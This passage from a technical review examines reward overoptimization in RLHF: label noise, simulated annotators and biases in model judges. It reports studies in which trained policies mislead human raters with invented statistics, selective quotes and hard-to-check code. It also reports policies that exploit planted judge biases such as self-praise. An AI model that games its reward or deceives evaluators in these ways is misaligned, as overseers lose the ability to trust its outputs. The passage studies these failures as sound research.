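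A human-rated curve can show a proxy's bias toward length only to the extent that the proxy favors length more than the raters do. Labelers edited summaries to improve them, and other labelers preferred the edited version 89% of the time when it was longer and 76% of the time when it was shorter. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model also preferred the longer edits 89% of the time, but preferred the shorter ones only 66% of the time. Optimizing against it would push length past the point that people like, which a human-rated curve can show.

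### Answers that mislead the raters

Optimization can also change how often raters make mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), using tasks where they could check the answers independently of their raters. They measured how often raters thought an answer was correct (approval) and how often it was correct (correctness).

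In one task, Wen and colleagues used PPO to train a policy, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, to answer a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens. The policy had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had determined the correct choice. The policy was trained against two reward models. The task-specific one imitated human judgments of such arguments, and the general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers.

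The other task was to write Python programs, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, 34 on average. The researchers based the proxy on how they saw people check code. Their subjects wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the proxy rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests.

Thirty-five experienced readers rated the answers to questions, and 10 computing students rated the programs. The readers had three minutes per answer, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run the code. Both groups judged the outputs of the initial and the trained policy on 250 questions per task without knowing which policy had written them, and they earned more for correct judgments.

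| Task and proxy | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely increased in any of the three experiments. A 58.5% error rate on a choice between two answers is worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that both policies got wrong, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions the policy failed.

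Raters used the full three minutes for both policies' arguments and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds versus 540), so less careful checking doesn't explain the result. In each experiment, between 71% and 90% of raters made more errors on the trained policy's outputs.

The outputs suggest how the raters went wrong. The trained policy invented statistics and quoted the passage selectively, and it contradicted itself less often. Its programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests. In one case the trained policy's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The initial policy's program failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's, so the rater favored the worse program.

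Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on correctness. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and raters approved far fewer additional wrong outputs. This suggests that the cause was the proxy rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### Why approval can rise while quality falls

If a share c of the outputs is correct, and raters approve a fraction a of the correct outputs and a fraction f of the wrong ones, then

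approval = c·a + (1 − c)·f

Suppose that half of the initial policy's programs are correct and that raters approve 70% of correct programs. These two numbers are invented, but the table below uses the values of f that Wen and colleagues measured for programs.

| Policy | Correct | Wrong outputs approved | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 50% | 29.6% | 49.8% |
| Trained, raters no more often misled | 35% | 29.6% | 43.7% |
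| Trained, raters misled more often | 35% | 47.9% | 55.6% |

In the second row, correctness falls by 15 points but human approval falls by only 6. In the third row, approval rises. With these numbers, correctness could fall from 50% to 9% before approval dropped below its starting value. Collecting more ratings would make the estimate of approval more precise, but it would not make approval a better measure of correctness.

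A fall in a human-rated curve is stronger evidence than a rise. Raters in the summarization project could check a summary of under 48 tokens against a single Reddit post, and the overoptimized summaries had obvious faults. On harder tasks, the same raters might have approved of the overoptimized policy.

### A dispute about the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and argue that major bugs may explain much of the result. They report that on the question task, the reward model saw the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage. It therefore couldn't reward answers for being correct, though it could still reward plausible ones. The original paper's list of training data is consistent with this, since it doesn't include the passage among the reward model's inputs.

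The critics also found that the policy's copy of the passage was cut so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. A policy that can't work out the right answer can only raise its reward by arguing better. The critics fixed these problems in the experiment with the general reward model and found no evidence for the original claim. They also list problems in the programming experiment but didn't rerun it. They don't dispute the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

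The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training produces misleading policies, but it has less effect on the finding about raters. Whatever made the policy more persuasive, raters with an incentive to be right approved 70.2% of its wrong answers after training, compared with 46.7% before. A curve of human ratings for that policy would have risen by 9.4 points. How often this happens in a properly built experiment is still uncertain.

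### More raters, more time and more help

Having several people rate each output helps only when most of them are right. Suppose three raters judge a wrong answer independently and the majority decides. If each rater approves it 41.0% of the time, the rate before training with the task-specific reward model, the majority approves it 37% of the time. If each approves it 65.1% of the time, the rate after training, the majority approves it 72% of the time.

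Agreement between raters is a poor check on accuracy. When raters judged programs, their verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with actual correctness. Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement. Researchers in the summarization project agreed with each other 73% of the time on one set of comparisons, about as often as hired labelers did on the training data. Their agreement rose to about 95% on cases they had discussed, at a much higher cost per comparison.

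More time probably would have helped the raters on the question task. They had three minutes, but a passage of 5,000 tokens is around 3,750 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. At that rate, the 22,000 judgments for a ten-point curve would take 5,500 hours, compared with 150 hours for the whole human study by Wen and colleagues. They did not vary the raters' skill and used a single time limit for each task, so their results don't show how much of the error would remain with better raters or longer checks.

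Another option is to make answers easier to check. *WebGPT* required its model to quote passages from web pages to support its answers, so that raters could check a claim against its source instead of researching it themselves. Nakano and colleagues expected this to make the labels more accurate and less noisy, but warned that it rewards a policy for choosing references that raters will find convincing, even if these don't represent the evidence fairly. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the trained policy's selective quotations caused trouble even for raters who tried to check them against the passage.

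## Language models as simulated annotators

The cheapest way to collect comparisons is to give a language model an instruction and two responses and ask which response is better. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* includes a well-known prompt of this kind, which also instructs the model to ignore the order and length of the responses.

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) used such prompts to simulate a crowd of raters, then ran the same optimization experiments with the simulated crowd and with real people. They wanted to let researchers compare training methods in simulation before paying for human labels. A thousand comparisons cost $300 from crowdworkers and $12 from the models.

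### How the simulated crowd works

The crowd has 13 annotators, each a combination of a model and a prompt. Five use GPT-4, four use ChatGPT and four use Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The prompts differ in format, in the number of worked examples and in how many pairs the model judges at once. One GPT-4 prompt includes an instruction to prefer long responses, and another includes an instruction to prefer short ones. All 13 annotators sample their answers at random, so an annotator can give different answers for the same pair. The simulator shuffles the order of the two responses because the models often favor the one that comes first.

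For training labels, the simulator also reverses 25% of choices by replacing half of the labels with coin tosses, which disagree with the annotators half the time. Only the other half needs a model, so the cost falls to $6 per thousand.

For evaluation, the same 13 annotators compare a policy's responses with Davinci003's on 805 instructions, without flips. Flips would halve each win rate's distance from 50% without changing the ranking of the policies.

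Dubois and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 10,000 instructions to produce the initial policy. They collected comparisons of its responses to another 10,000 instructions, once from the simulator and once from 16 crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test. They then trained reward models on each set of comparisons and optimized against them.

### How closely it matches people

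The simulated annotators agreed with the majority vote of three people on 65% of pairs, and another person agreed with it on 66%. But one GPT-4 prompt on its own also reached 65%, and another reached 68%, so by this measure the 13 simulated annotators were no better than a single prompt.

Dubois and colleagues argued that a simulator should also reproduce the inconsistency of human raters. They measured how often one label for a pair differed from the majority of three others from the same source, and called this rate the annotator's variance.

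| Source of labels | Variance |
|---|---|
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 |
| Pool of 13 annotators | 0.26 |
| People | 0.35 |
| Pool with 25% flips | 0.43 |

They also tested the whole procedure by comparing a ranking of methods trained and evaluated in the simulator with a ranking of the same methods trained and evaluated with people. The rank correlation was 0.98. The rankings include four models that they hadn't trained themselves, among them GPT-4 and the original LLaMA, which are so far apart in quality that almost any judge would order them correctly. Without those four, the correlation is 0.94, based on six models, two of which trade adjacent places between the rankings.

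This is good evidence that the simulator can pick out the better of two quite different methods. It is weaker evidence about overoptimization, because each method contributes a single win rate and the correlation doesn't test whether win rates rise and fall in the same way.

### A fall that one GPT-4 prompt missed

To test that, Dubois and colleagues increased the number of PPO steps, the n in best-of-n, and the number of samples in expert iteration, which fine-tunes the policy on best-of-n responses. They plotted the win rate against the average proxy reward in three settings:

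- With human labels and human judges, the win rate rose and then fell.
- With noisy labels from the 13 annotators, and the same annotators as judges, it also rose and then fell.
- With labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, and the same prompt as judge, it didn't fall.

The single prompt also made best-of-1024 look much better than PPO. People had ranked PPO higher, which won 55.1% of comparisons against Davinci003, while best-of-1024 won 50.7%. A researcher who relied on the single prompt would have optimized for too long and probably chosen the wrong method.

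The labels and the judge changed together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. GPT-4 was scoring policies trained on its own labels, and win rates might have fallen in the third setting if people had been the judges. The horizontal axis also shows a different reward model's score in each setting, so the plots don't show whether the optimization went equally far in all three.

### How much label noise a fall requires

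Dubois and colleagues then varied the simulator's components separately, using only best-of-n. Without flips, the win rate kept rising with n, whether the labels came from the single GPT-4 prompt or from all 13 annotators. Adding flips to the single prompt seemed enough to make the win rate fall. The fall was strongest with both flips and 13 annotators, but the flips accounted for most of it.

They used 25% flips because that was the smallest rate they tried that produced a fall. They list the other rates inconsistently. The appendix text gives 0.17%, 25% and 35%, while the plot's caption gives 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%. The 0.17% is probably a misprint for 17.5%.

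As a rough model, suppose that each label from the pool independently matches the pool's usual choice with probability 0.80. The variance is then 0.26, which matches the measured value. Flipping 25% of the labels lowers the probability to 0.65 and raises the variance to 0.43, which also matches. Like raters' mistakes, flips shrink measured preferences. A flip rate of f multiplies them by 1 − 2f, so measuring a preference equally well takes 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many labels.

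| Flip rate | Variance | Clean labels that 10,000 labels are worth | Fall in best-of-n win rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 10,000 | No |
| 17.5% | 0.39 | 4,200 | No |
| 25% | 0.43 | 2,500 | Yes |
| 35% | 0.48 | 900 | Yes |

Under the same assumptions, a flip rate of about 11% would reproduce the human variance of 0.35. The simulated labels with a 17.5% flip rate were therefore noisier than human ones, yet best-of-n showed no fall. So random noise at the human level doesn't seem to explain the fall that Dubois and colleagues saw with human labels. People may be inconsistent in ways that are harder for a reward model to average out, or their consistent tastes may be harder to learn.

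The flip rate was chosen because it produced a fall, so the simulator's fall is not independent evidence that human-like noise causes overoptimization. The ablation also leaves out PPO, which can optimize much further than best-of-n. Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall without random flips in their labels, so overoptimization does not in general require flips.

Flips also limit the scale of the proxy. If the annotators always prefer A to B and 25% of labels are flipped, A wins only 75% of the recorded comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a score difference of ln 3, about 1.1, however much better A is. This may be one reason Dubois and colleagues settled on a KL penalty coefficient of 0.002 for PPO with simulated labels and 0.02 with human labels. They warn that suitable settings don't carry over from the simulator.

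Some recent experiments still add label flips. *PORT* (2026), which proposes a training method that resists noisy labels, reverses labels with probability 0.3 in its AlpacaFarm experiments. By the calculation above, that would make 10,000 labels about as informative as 1,600 unflipped ones.

### A faithful simulator and a good teacher

Simulated labels can also be used to train a policy for actual use. Dubois and colleagues tested this by asking people to judge policies trained on three kinds of labels, measuring each policy's win rate against Davinci003.

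| Policy | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO on human labels | 55% |
| Best-of-16 on human labels | 51% |
| PPO on labels from one GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Starting policy | 44% |
| PPO on noisy labels from 13 annotators | 43% |

Each win rate has a standard error of slightly under 2 points. PPO on the noisy simulated labels therefore did not improve the policy, while PPO on the GPT-4 labels clearly improved it.

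Dubois and colleagues describe a trade-off between a simulator's faithfulness and the performance of the models it trains. A simulator that reproduces overoptimization trains worse models, so they recommend it for comparing methods and a single consistent annotator for training models that people will use.

Noise can't be the whole explanation, because human labels trained the best policy despite being much less consistent than GPT-4's, with a variance of 0.35 against 0.10. It probably helped that the human labels came from the same kind of people who judged the result. GPT-4's choices can be consistent and still differ systematically from people's. The majority of four labels from one of the best GPT-4 prompts differed from the majority of four human labels on 33% of pairs, although part of that difference is noise in the human majority.

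Some of the human-trained policy's advantage may also come from length. People chose the longer response 62% of the time, and the simulated annotators did so 64% of the time. Both also preferred responses with lists. The average response grew from 278 characters in the starting policy to 683 after 40 PPO steps on human labels. Dubois and colleagues still found invented facts in the longer answers and were unsure whether accuracy had improved.

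The human judges even preferred the 7-billion-parameter PPO policy to ChatGPT, which won 52.9% of its comparisons. This was probably because the researchers had told ChatGPT to stay under 1,000 characters. In a slightly different simulated evaluation without that limit, ChatGPT won 89% and the PPO policy 44%.

### When one judge labels and scores

The transfer test measures how much a simulated judge can overstate progress. According to the simulated annotators, PPO on noisy labels raised the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8%. According to people, the best such policy had a win rate of 43%, compared with 44% for the starting policy. The two estimates of the improvement differ by about 11 points, or three standard errors.

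The random flips affect only the training labels, so the evaluation can detect the errors that a reward model learns from them. The annotators' tastes, however, affect both the labels and the evaluation. The same problem arises when a gold reward model labels the training data. Rafailov and colleagues avoided it in their tests of direct alignment by using GPT-4 to judge policies that had learned from human choices.

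Later experiments sometimes use two models from the same family, instead of a single model, as the training judge and the final grader. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) trains policies with either Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, then grades all of them with GPT-OSS-120B. If the two GPT-OSS models share biases, the final grades will favor the policies trained with GPT-OSS-20B.

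Judges differ in how much they favor responses from their own model family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to responses from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge gave its own family a win rate 3.8 points higher than the other judges did, and a Llama judge 2.6 points higher, while a Qwen judge gave its own family a win rate 2.8 points lower. Higher scores for a judge's own responses may reflect better quality rather than bias, so *Beyond the Surface* subtracts a separate estimate of quality from the judge's score.

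A constant preference can't change the shape of a win-rate curve, as Yang and colleagues argue. One that grew during optimization would, and there is some evidence that it could grow. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges' preference for their own responses increased with response length on a medical benchmark and a programming one, and optimized policies often write longer answers. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favor models trained on data the judge had generated. This effect may be smaller for a policy that learns from a judge's choices, because it copies less from the judge than a policy that learns from the judge's text.

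Switching to a judge from another model family helps less than expected because models from different companies agree with each other more than they agree with people. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports a difference in correlation of 0.11 to 0.15 across several rating scales on one set of questions.

### Model judges on optimized answers

Even without optimization, a language model is often a poor substitute for a human rater. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for deciding when the substitution is justified. The test takes three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks that disagreement among the three rises by no more than a set limit, 10% by default. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or in 95 when each used its best prompt. The result depended mainly on the task.

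In overoptimization experiments, a judge must also stay reliable as the policy adapts to a proxy. The evidence for short factual answers is encouraging. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) compared several judges with people on 100 answers from before reinforcement learning and 100 from after it. Agreement with people rose after training for most judges, reaching 95% for the judge the paper relied on, and no judge accepted an answer that people had rejected. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning made the answers more definite, which made them easier to check.

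Open-ended answers are harder to judge, and there are fewer checks on those judgments. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025), which optimizes prompts instead of policies, asked 10 people to compare 20 pairs of outputs that its judge had scored differently. On average, 87% of them preferred the higher-scoring output. This agreement is reassuring, but the sample is far too small to detect a bias that develops during optimization.

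Mahmoud and colleagues tested their panel of three judges more thoroughly, against about 3,200 expert pass-or-fail labels in each of two subjects. Each judge scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 on a measure that weighs errors on passes and failures equally. But the experts labelled answers from GPT-4 models rather than from the policies trained with reinforcement learning in the experiment, so the test doesn't show whether the panel remained as accurate on optimized answers.

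They also found that the same three judges could reverse their preference when their instructions changed. In a medical run with a strong training grader, the judges preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the checklist, but preferred the initial policy's answer on 78.4% when they scored overall quality without it. On a scale of 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. Whether this run counts as overoptimized therefore depends on the judges' instructions.

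*OPD Before RL* (2026) found a similarly large effect from changing how a judge grades. During reinforcement learning, the baseline policy's answers increasingly included claims that they met the checklist, even when the requested explanation was missing. The paper had a judge regrade a set of answers, giving credit for content only when it could quote supporting text. The mean score fell from 0.83 to 0.42, and most of the drop came from the regrading itself rather than the later check of the quotations. The paper uses keyword screening to select some training answers for regrading, so this set may contain more suspicious answers than usual.

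Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge to detect when a policy exploited them. A Qwen3.5-27B model scored answers against a checklist, and a second copy added a 0.5 bonus for a feature such as self-praise or particular words. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy in eight settings, and in six the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it stalled or fell.

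Wang and colleagues then tested the policies on outside benchmarks. A policy trained on instruction-following tasks with a bonus for self-praise scored 23.7 on an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers in pairs, the self-praising policy scored higher, 10.5 against 8.5. They suggest that its habits may match the pairwise judge's preferences. The damage did show up on Arena-Hard in a similar run on medical questions, with 8.5 against 10.6, so whether the benchmark misses it depends on the policy.

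Policies can find such biases without any hint. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated optimizer that discovered its judge's sensitivity to keywords, although nothing in its history of changes pointed to it. The paper also reports an attempt to calibrate a judge of code quality on 54 expert-scored repositories. After six rounds, the judge gave the same score as the expert 52% of the time. The biggest improvement came from making the judge write its reasons before its score, not from refining the instructions.

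A researcher could apply Omar and colleagues' test at each level of optimization to see whether a judge gets worse as optimization increases. They found that about 100 items are often enough, so with three human labels per item, each level would need about 300 labels, far fewer than a precise human-rated curve needs. However, the test compares the judge with a typical rater, so a judge could still pass on answers that mislead both it and the raters.

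## Whether overoptimization appears without label noise

In AlpacaFarm, best-of-n made responses worse only after Dubois and colleagues had flipped a quarter or more of the training labels. Without flips, the win rate rose for as long as they increased n. Other experiments found that the true objective fell even with perfectly clean labels, so overoptimization doesn't require label noise. But noise seems to make the fall start after less optimization, so an experiment that stops early may show a fall only if its labels are noisy.

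### Falls with clean labels

The clearest evidence that overoptimization can occur without label noise comes from Gao and colleagues, whose gold model labelled every training pair without noise. As optimization increased, gold reward still rose and then fell, under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. The proxies were inaccurate because they were smaller than the gold model and were trained on a limited sample of its labels.

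Coste and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment with and without label noise. The gold model labelled 46,000 pairs of responses. They kept one copy of the labels clean and reversed 25% of them in another. For each setting, they trained five proxies that differed only in random seed.

Coste and colleagues explain in an appendix that they used 25% label noise in their best-of-n experiments to highlight overoptimization, which was difficult to observe with clean labels at the amount of best-of-n they could run. They report that some of the five 44-million-parameter proxies trained on clean labels still overoptimized, but the one with the highest validation loss did not. A researcher who trained only one proxy could therefore have found overoptimization or missed it, and the validation loss wouldn't have shown which to expect.

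The five proxies also came to disagree more about the policy's responses during PPO. With clean labels, their disagreement started low and nearly tripled when the policy trained on their average score. With 25% of the labels flipped, it started much higher and grew about 2.5 times. So training moved the policy towards responses that the proxies scored inconsistently, even without flipped labels.

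That movement may also explain how random flips can make gold reward fall at all. Gao and colleagues showed that gold reward would keep rising if a proxy's errors were independent of quality and normally distributed. But a reward model trained on randomly flipped labels probably doesn't make random errors. Its errors are likely to be largest on kinds of responses that few comparisons cover, and strong optimization leads to those responses.

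### How much information a flip removes

None of the experiments includes a calculation of how much information its label flips remove. For close pairs, a label with probability e of being flipped carries (1 − 2e)² times as much information as a clean one, which is the rule applied to AlpacaFarm's labels. Flipping a quarter of the labels therefore loses about three quarters of the information.

For pairs that aren't close, the loss is greater. If response A beats response B with probability p before flips and p′ after them, the share of information about the score difference that survives is

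(1 − 2e)² · p(1 − p) / ( p′(1 − p′) )

| Chance that A wins, without flips | Information left after 25% flips |
|---|---|
| 50% | 25% |
| 73% | 21% |
| 95% | 6% |
| 99% | 1% |

When A wins 99% of the time, its rare losses indicate how far ahead it is. Flipped labels add so many false losses that the real ones become almost impossible to detect. In the experiments by Gao et al. and Coste et al., clean labels record only which response scored higher, so the formula doesn't apply directly. In the equivalent calculation in bits, labels keep 19% of their information at a flip rate of 25%. By either measure, the 46,000 noisy labels that Coste et al. used contain at most as much information as about 11,500 clean ones.

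Label noise is one of three ways to get a poor proxy, along with too few labels and too small a reward model. Gao and colleagues hypothesized that two reward models with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimization, whatever combination of model size and data produced that loss, and found weak evidence for this. Coste and colleagues' comparison of proxies across seeds doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the proxies' losses differed slightly, but it does show that the hypothesis can't predict how an individual proxy will behave.

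In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) prove that more data can make up for flipped labels in a simplified mathematical model of direct alignment methods such as DPO. If the preferences are easy to tell apart and there are enough comparisons, the trained model still orders almost all new pairs correctly at flip rates approaching 50%. If the preferences are hard to tell apart, the model needs far more data. The result applies to new pairs of the same kind as the training pairs, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the unusual responses that optimization finds.

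### Uniform flips, close calls and shared bias

Real raters don't make mistakes at a constant rate. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) contrasts two cases. In the first, a user asks to reschedule something for 10 AM and one of the two responses says 2 PM, so almost everyone will pick the other. In the second, one response offers practical help and the other offers reassurance, and raters who value different things will disagree. The paper stipulates that practical help is the true preference, so a vote for reassurance counts as noise, though it could equally be a legitimate difference of opinion.

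Im and Li model two kinds of label noise. In the first, every label has the same chance of being reversed. In the second, the Bradley-Terry formula generates the labels, so mistakes are more common when the two scores are close. Labels are wrong 45% of the time when the scores differ by 0.2, and 5% of the time when they differ by 3.

At the same overall error rate, errors on close pairs do less damage than uniform flips. If half the pairs are toss-ups and raters always get the other half right, a quarter of the labels are wrong, but the labels keep half their information. Uniform flips at that rate would leave only a quarter. The mistakes also matter less, because the wrong response in a toss-up is almost as good as the right one.

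A bias that raters share doesn't average out. The table compares three patterns of error when nine raters judge every pair and the majority decides. Each pattern makes 25% of individual labels wrong.

| Pattern of errors | Pairs with a wrong majority | Are the mistakes costly? |
|---|---|---|
| Every label has a 25% chance of being wrong | 5% | They can be |
| Half the pairs are toss-ups, the rest always right | 25% | No, the responses are about equally good |
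| Raters all get the same quarter of the pairs wrong | 25% | They can be, and the proxy learns them |

If raters consistently prefer a padded answer to a better short one, more labels train the proxy to reproduce that preference more accurately. An experiment with a gold model can't contain this error, because the gold model's scores are correct by definition.

Aouad and colleagues tested errors on close pairs with much more data. In one arm, the label always favored the response that the gold model scored higher. In the other, they sampled each label once using the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. Both arms used the same initial weights, order of comparisons and evaluation responses, so only the labels differed. If gold scores were normally distributed, the noisy labels would keep about 16% of the information in clean ones, compared with 11% for uniform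 flips at the same rate.

In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, peak gold reward grew with the number of comparisons in the same pattern with and without label noise. The fit was a little looser with noise, with an R² of 0.951 instead of 0.992 for best-of-n against a 0.6-billion-parameter proxy. This analysis uses only the peak of each curve, for n up to 8,192. They don't discuss whether gold reward declines after the peak, and the peaks would fit equally well either way. The noise arm is therefore good evidence about how much optimization can achieve with noisy labels, but not about whether noise causes a decline.

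They also prove that noise leaves the upper limit on the gain in gold reward unchanged, and that a proxy can approach this limit given enough comparisons. The proof compares each of m responses with all the others and ranks them by their share of wins, so random mistakes cancel as m grows, though this could happen very slowly. If gold scores were normally distributed, a 33.6% error rate would put the noise scale at about 1.5 times their standard deviation. At that noise level, the proof's upper bound on the error from misranking drops below one standard deviation of reward only when m exceeds 10¹⁹. The true error is probably much smaller, but the theorem doesn't establish how many labels are enough in practice. It also assumes that each label errs independently, so it doesn't cover bias shared across labels.

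### Why AlpacaFarm saw no fall without flips

The table sets AlpacaFarm's best-of-n results beside the other experiments. The fourth column converts each set of labels with the (1 − 2e)² rule.

| Experiment | Labels | Flipped | Worth in unflipped labels | Proxy size (parameters) | Largest n | Fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 90,000 | 0% | 90,000 | 3 million to 3 billion | 60,000 | Yes |
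| Coste and colleagues | 46,000 | 0% | 46,000 | 44 million | 12,500 | For some seeds |
| Coste and colleagues | 46,000 | 25% | 11,500 | 44 million | 12,500 | Yes |
| Dubois and colleagues | 10,000 | 0% | 10,000 | 7 billion | 1,024 | No |
| Dubois and colleagues | 10,000 | 25% | 2,500 | 7 billion | 1,024 | Yes |

The limit on n is the best-supported explanation for why some experiments without label noise show no fall in gold reward. Dubois and colleagues stopped at about 1,000 samples, or 5.9 nats, and Coste and colleagues had trouble seeing a fall with clean labels even at 8.4 nats. Flipping labels makes the proxy worse, so gold reward peaks earlier and can start to fall within the range the experiment covers. However, the limit on n can't explain why PPO also showed no fall when a single GPT-4 prompt supplied the labels and judged the results.

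AlpacaFarm's proxies were as large as its policy, and larger proxies overoptimize less, though the ratio of proxy size to policy size probably isn't what matters. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) gave the proxy and the policy 1.3 billion parameters each, and gold reward still rose and then fell under ordinary PPO. However, 25% of their labels were flipped, so this doesn't settle what happens with clean labels. Gao and colleagues used clean labels and tested proxies both smaller and larger than their 1.2-billion-parameter policy. The part of their formula that produces the fall shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. A 7-billion-parameter proxy might therefore need a larger n before quality falls, but that extrapolates beyond the sizes they tested. AlpacaFarm also had only 10,000 labels, which should have made a fall more likely.

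Labels from one GPT-4 prompt are consistent, which may make them easy to imitate. But the pool of 13 annotators was much less consistent, and best-of-n showed no fall with the pool's unflipped labels either, so consistency isn't needed to explain the best-of-n result. Consistency might explain the PPO result, but Dubois and colleagues didn't test PPO on the pool's unflipped labels.

The remaining explanation is that the same annotators supplied the labels and judged the policies. This can hide some declines, but not all. In the experiments by Gao et al., Coste et al. and Ahmed et al., the same gold model labelled the comparisons and scored the policies, and gold reward still fell. How much the shared judge contributed in AlpacaFarm is unknown. Extending best-of-n on the unflipped labels to n = 12,500, with people judging a few points along the curve, would separate the effect of the shared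 judge from the effect of the limit on n.

In AlpacaFarm, performance fell once so many labels were flipped that the set carried about as much information as 2,500 unflipped ones. This is close to the threshold in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where proxies trained on fewer than 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The models and data differ too much to rule out coincidence, but 10,000 heavily flipped labels may be too few to train a reliable reward model.

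### How 25% flips became a convention

Dubois and colleagues chose a label noise rate of 25% because it produced overoptimization. Coste and colleagues adopted the same rate, but their main stated reason was that human annotators often disagree 25% of the time or more. They mentioned only in an appendix that the noise made overoptimization easier to see. Ahmed and colleagues also justified the noise as realistic, using AlpacaFarm data with 25% noise to "more closely model real-world data distributions".

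The claim is based on a confusion between how often raters disagree and how often one rater is wrong. Coste and colleagues cite human agreement of 60% to 75%. If raters make independent mistakes, this corresponds to error rates of 28% to 15%, so 25% is towards the noisy end. Im and Li cite reports that more than 25% of the labels in popular preference datasets are noisy, but nothing suggests that these errors are spread uniformly.

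Recent papers vary the noise rate more, though not always to study overoptimization. PORT, a noise-resistant training method, uses 30%. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reward model that relies on a small number of features, and trains it on 40,000 comparisons with noise rates from 10% to 40%. At 40%, it is about as accurate as a standard reward model trained with 10% to 20% noise. The test measures accuracy on held-out comparisons, so it doesn't show how the noise rate changes the point at which quality starts to fall.

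Testing a remedy only at a single high rate of label noise can make it look more important than it is. Coste and colleagues report that ensembles improved the final gold reward of best-of-n by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Some of that difference may come from the baseline, since an improvement of 0.3 is 30% of a score of 1.0 but 75% of a score of 0.4. The ensembles' win rates against single proxies differ less between clean and noisy labels. With 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensemble that penalizes disagreement won 57.2% of best-of-n comparisons with clean labels and 58.2% with noisy ones. Under PPO, it won 60.2% and 63.0%, and the standard deviations across the single proxies were about 3 points.

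Noise also changed which remedies worked. Averaging the five proxies' scores kept the true score from falling under best-of-n with clean labels, but not with 25% of labels flipped. Taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement among the proxies worked in both cases. Ahmed and colleagues proposed a version that needs less compute, a single reward model with three output layers whose lowest score becomes the reward. They tested it only on noisy labels, so their experiment doesn't show whether a developer with cleaner labels would need it.

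Uniform flips are also a favorable test for ensembles. Proxies trained with different seeds respond differently to random errors, so their disagreement can reveal a mistake. But if the raters share a bias, such as a preference for padded answers, all five proxies learn to overrate padding. Even the lowest of their scores is then too high, and there is little disagreement to penalize.

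## Tasks with checkable answers

Gold reward models, human raters and simulated annotators can all share the proxy's mistakes. In mathematics and programming, a researcher can avoid much of this problem by checking whether a final number matches the known solution or a program passes a test. These checks also take little enough compute to run on every response.

These experiments measure the true objective by comparing solutions with the exact answer or by running a large set of tests that is not used in optimization. The proxy is a weaker check, such as a smaller set of tests or a learned verifier, which is a model that estimates the probability that a solution is correct.

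### A learned verifier against the exact answer

An early curve of this kind predates the scaling laws of Gao and colleagues. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, wrote GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school problems that take two to eight steps to solve. Their method had four steps:

1. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model, the generator, on 7,500 of the problems.
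2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each of these problems, and a solution counted as correct if its final answer was right.
3. They trained a verifier on the resulting 750,000 labelled solutions to predict which were correct.
4. On new problems, the generator wrote many solutions and the verifier picked the one it scored highest.

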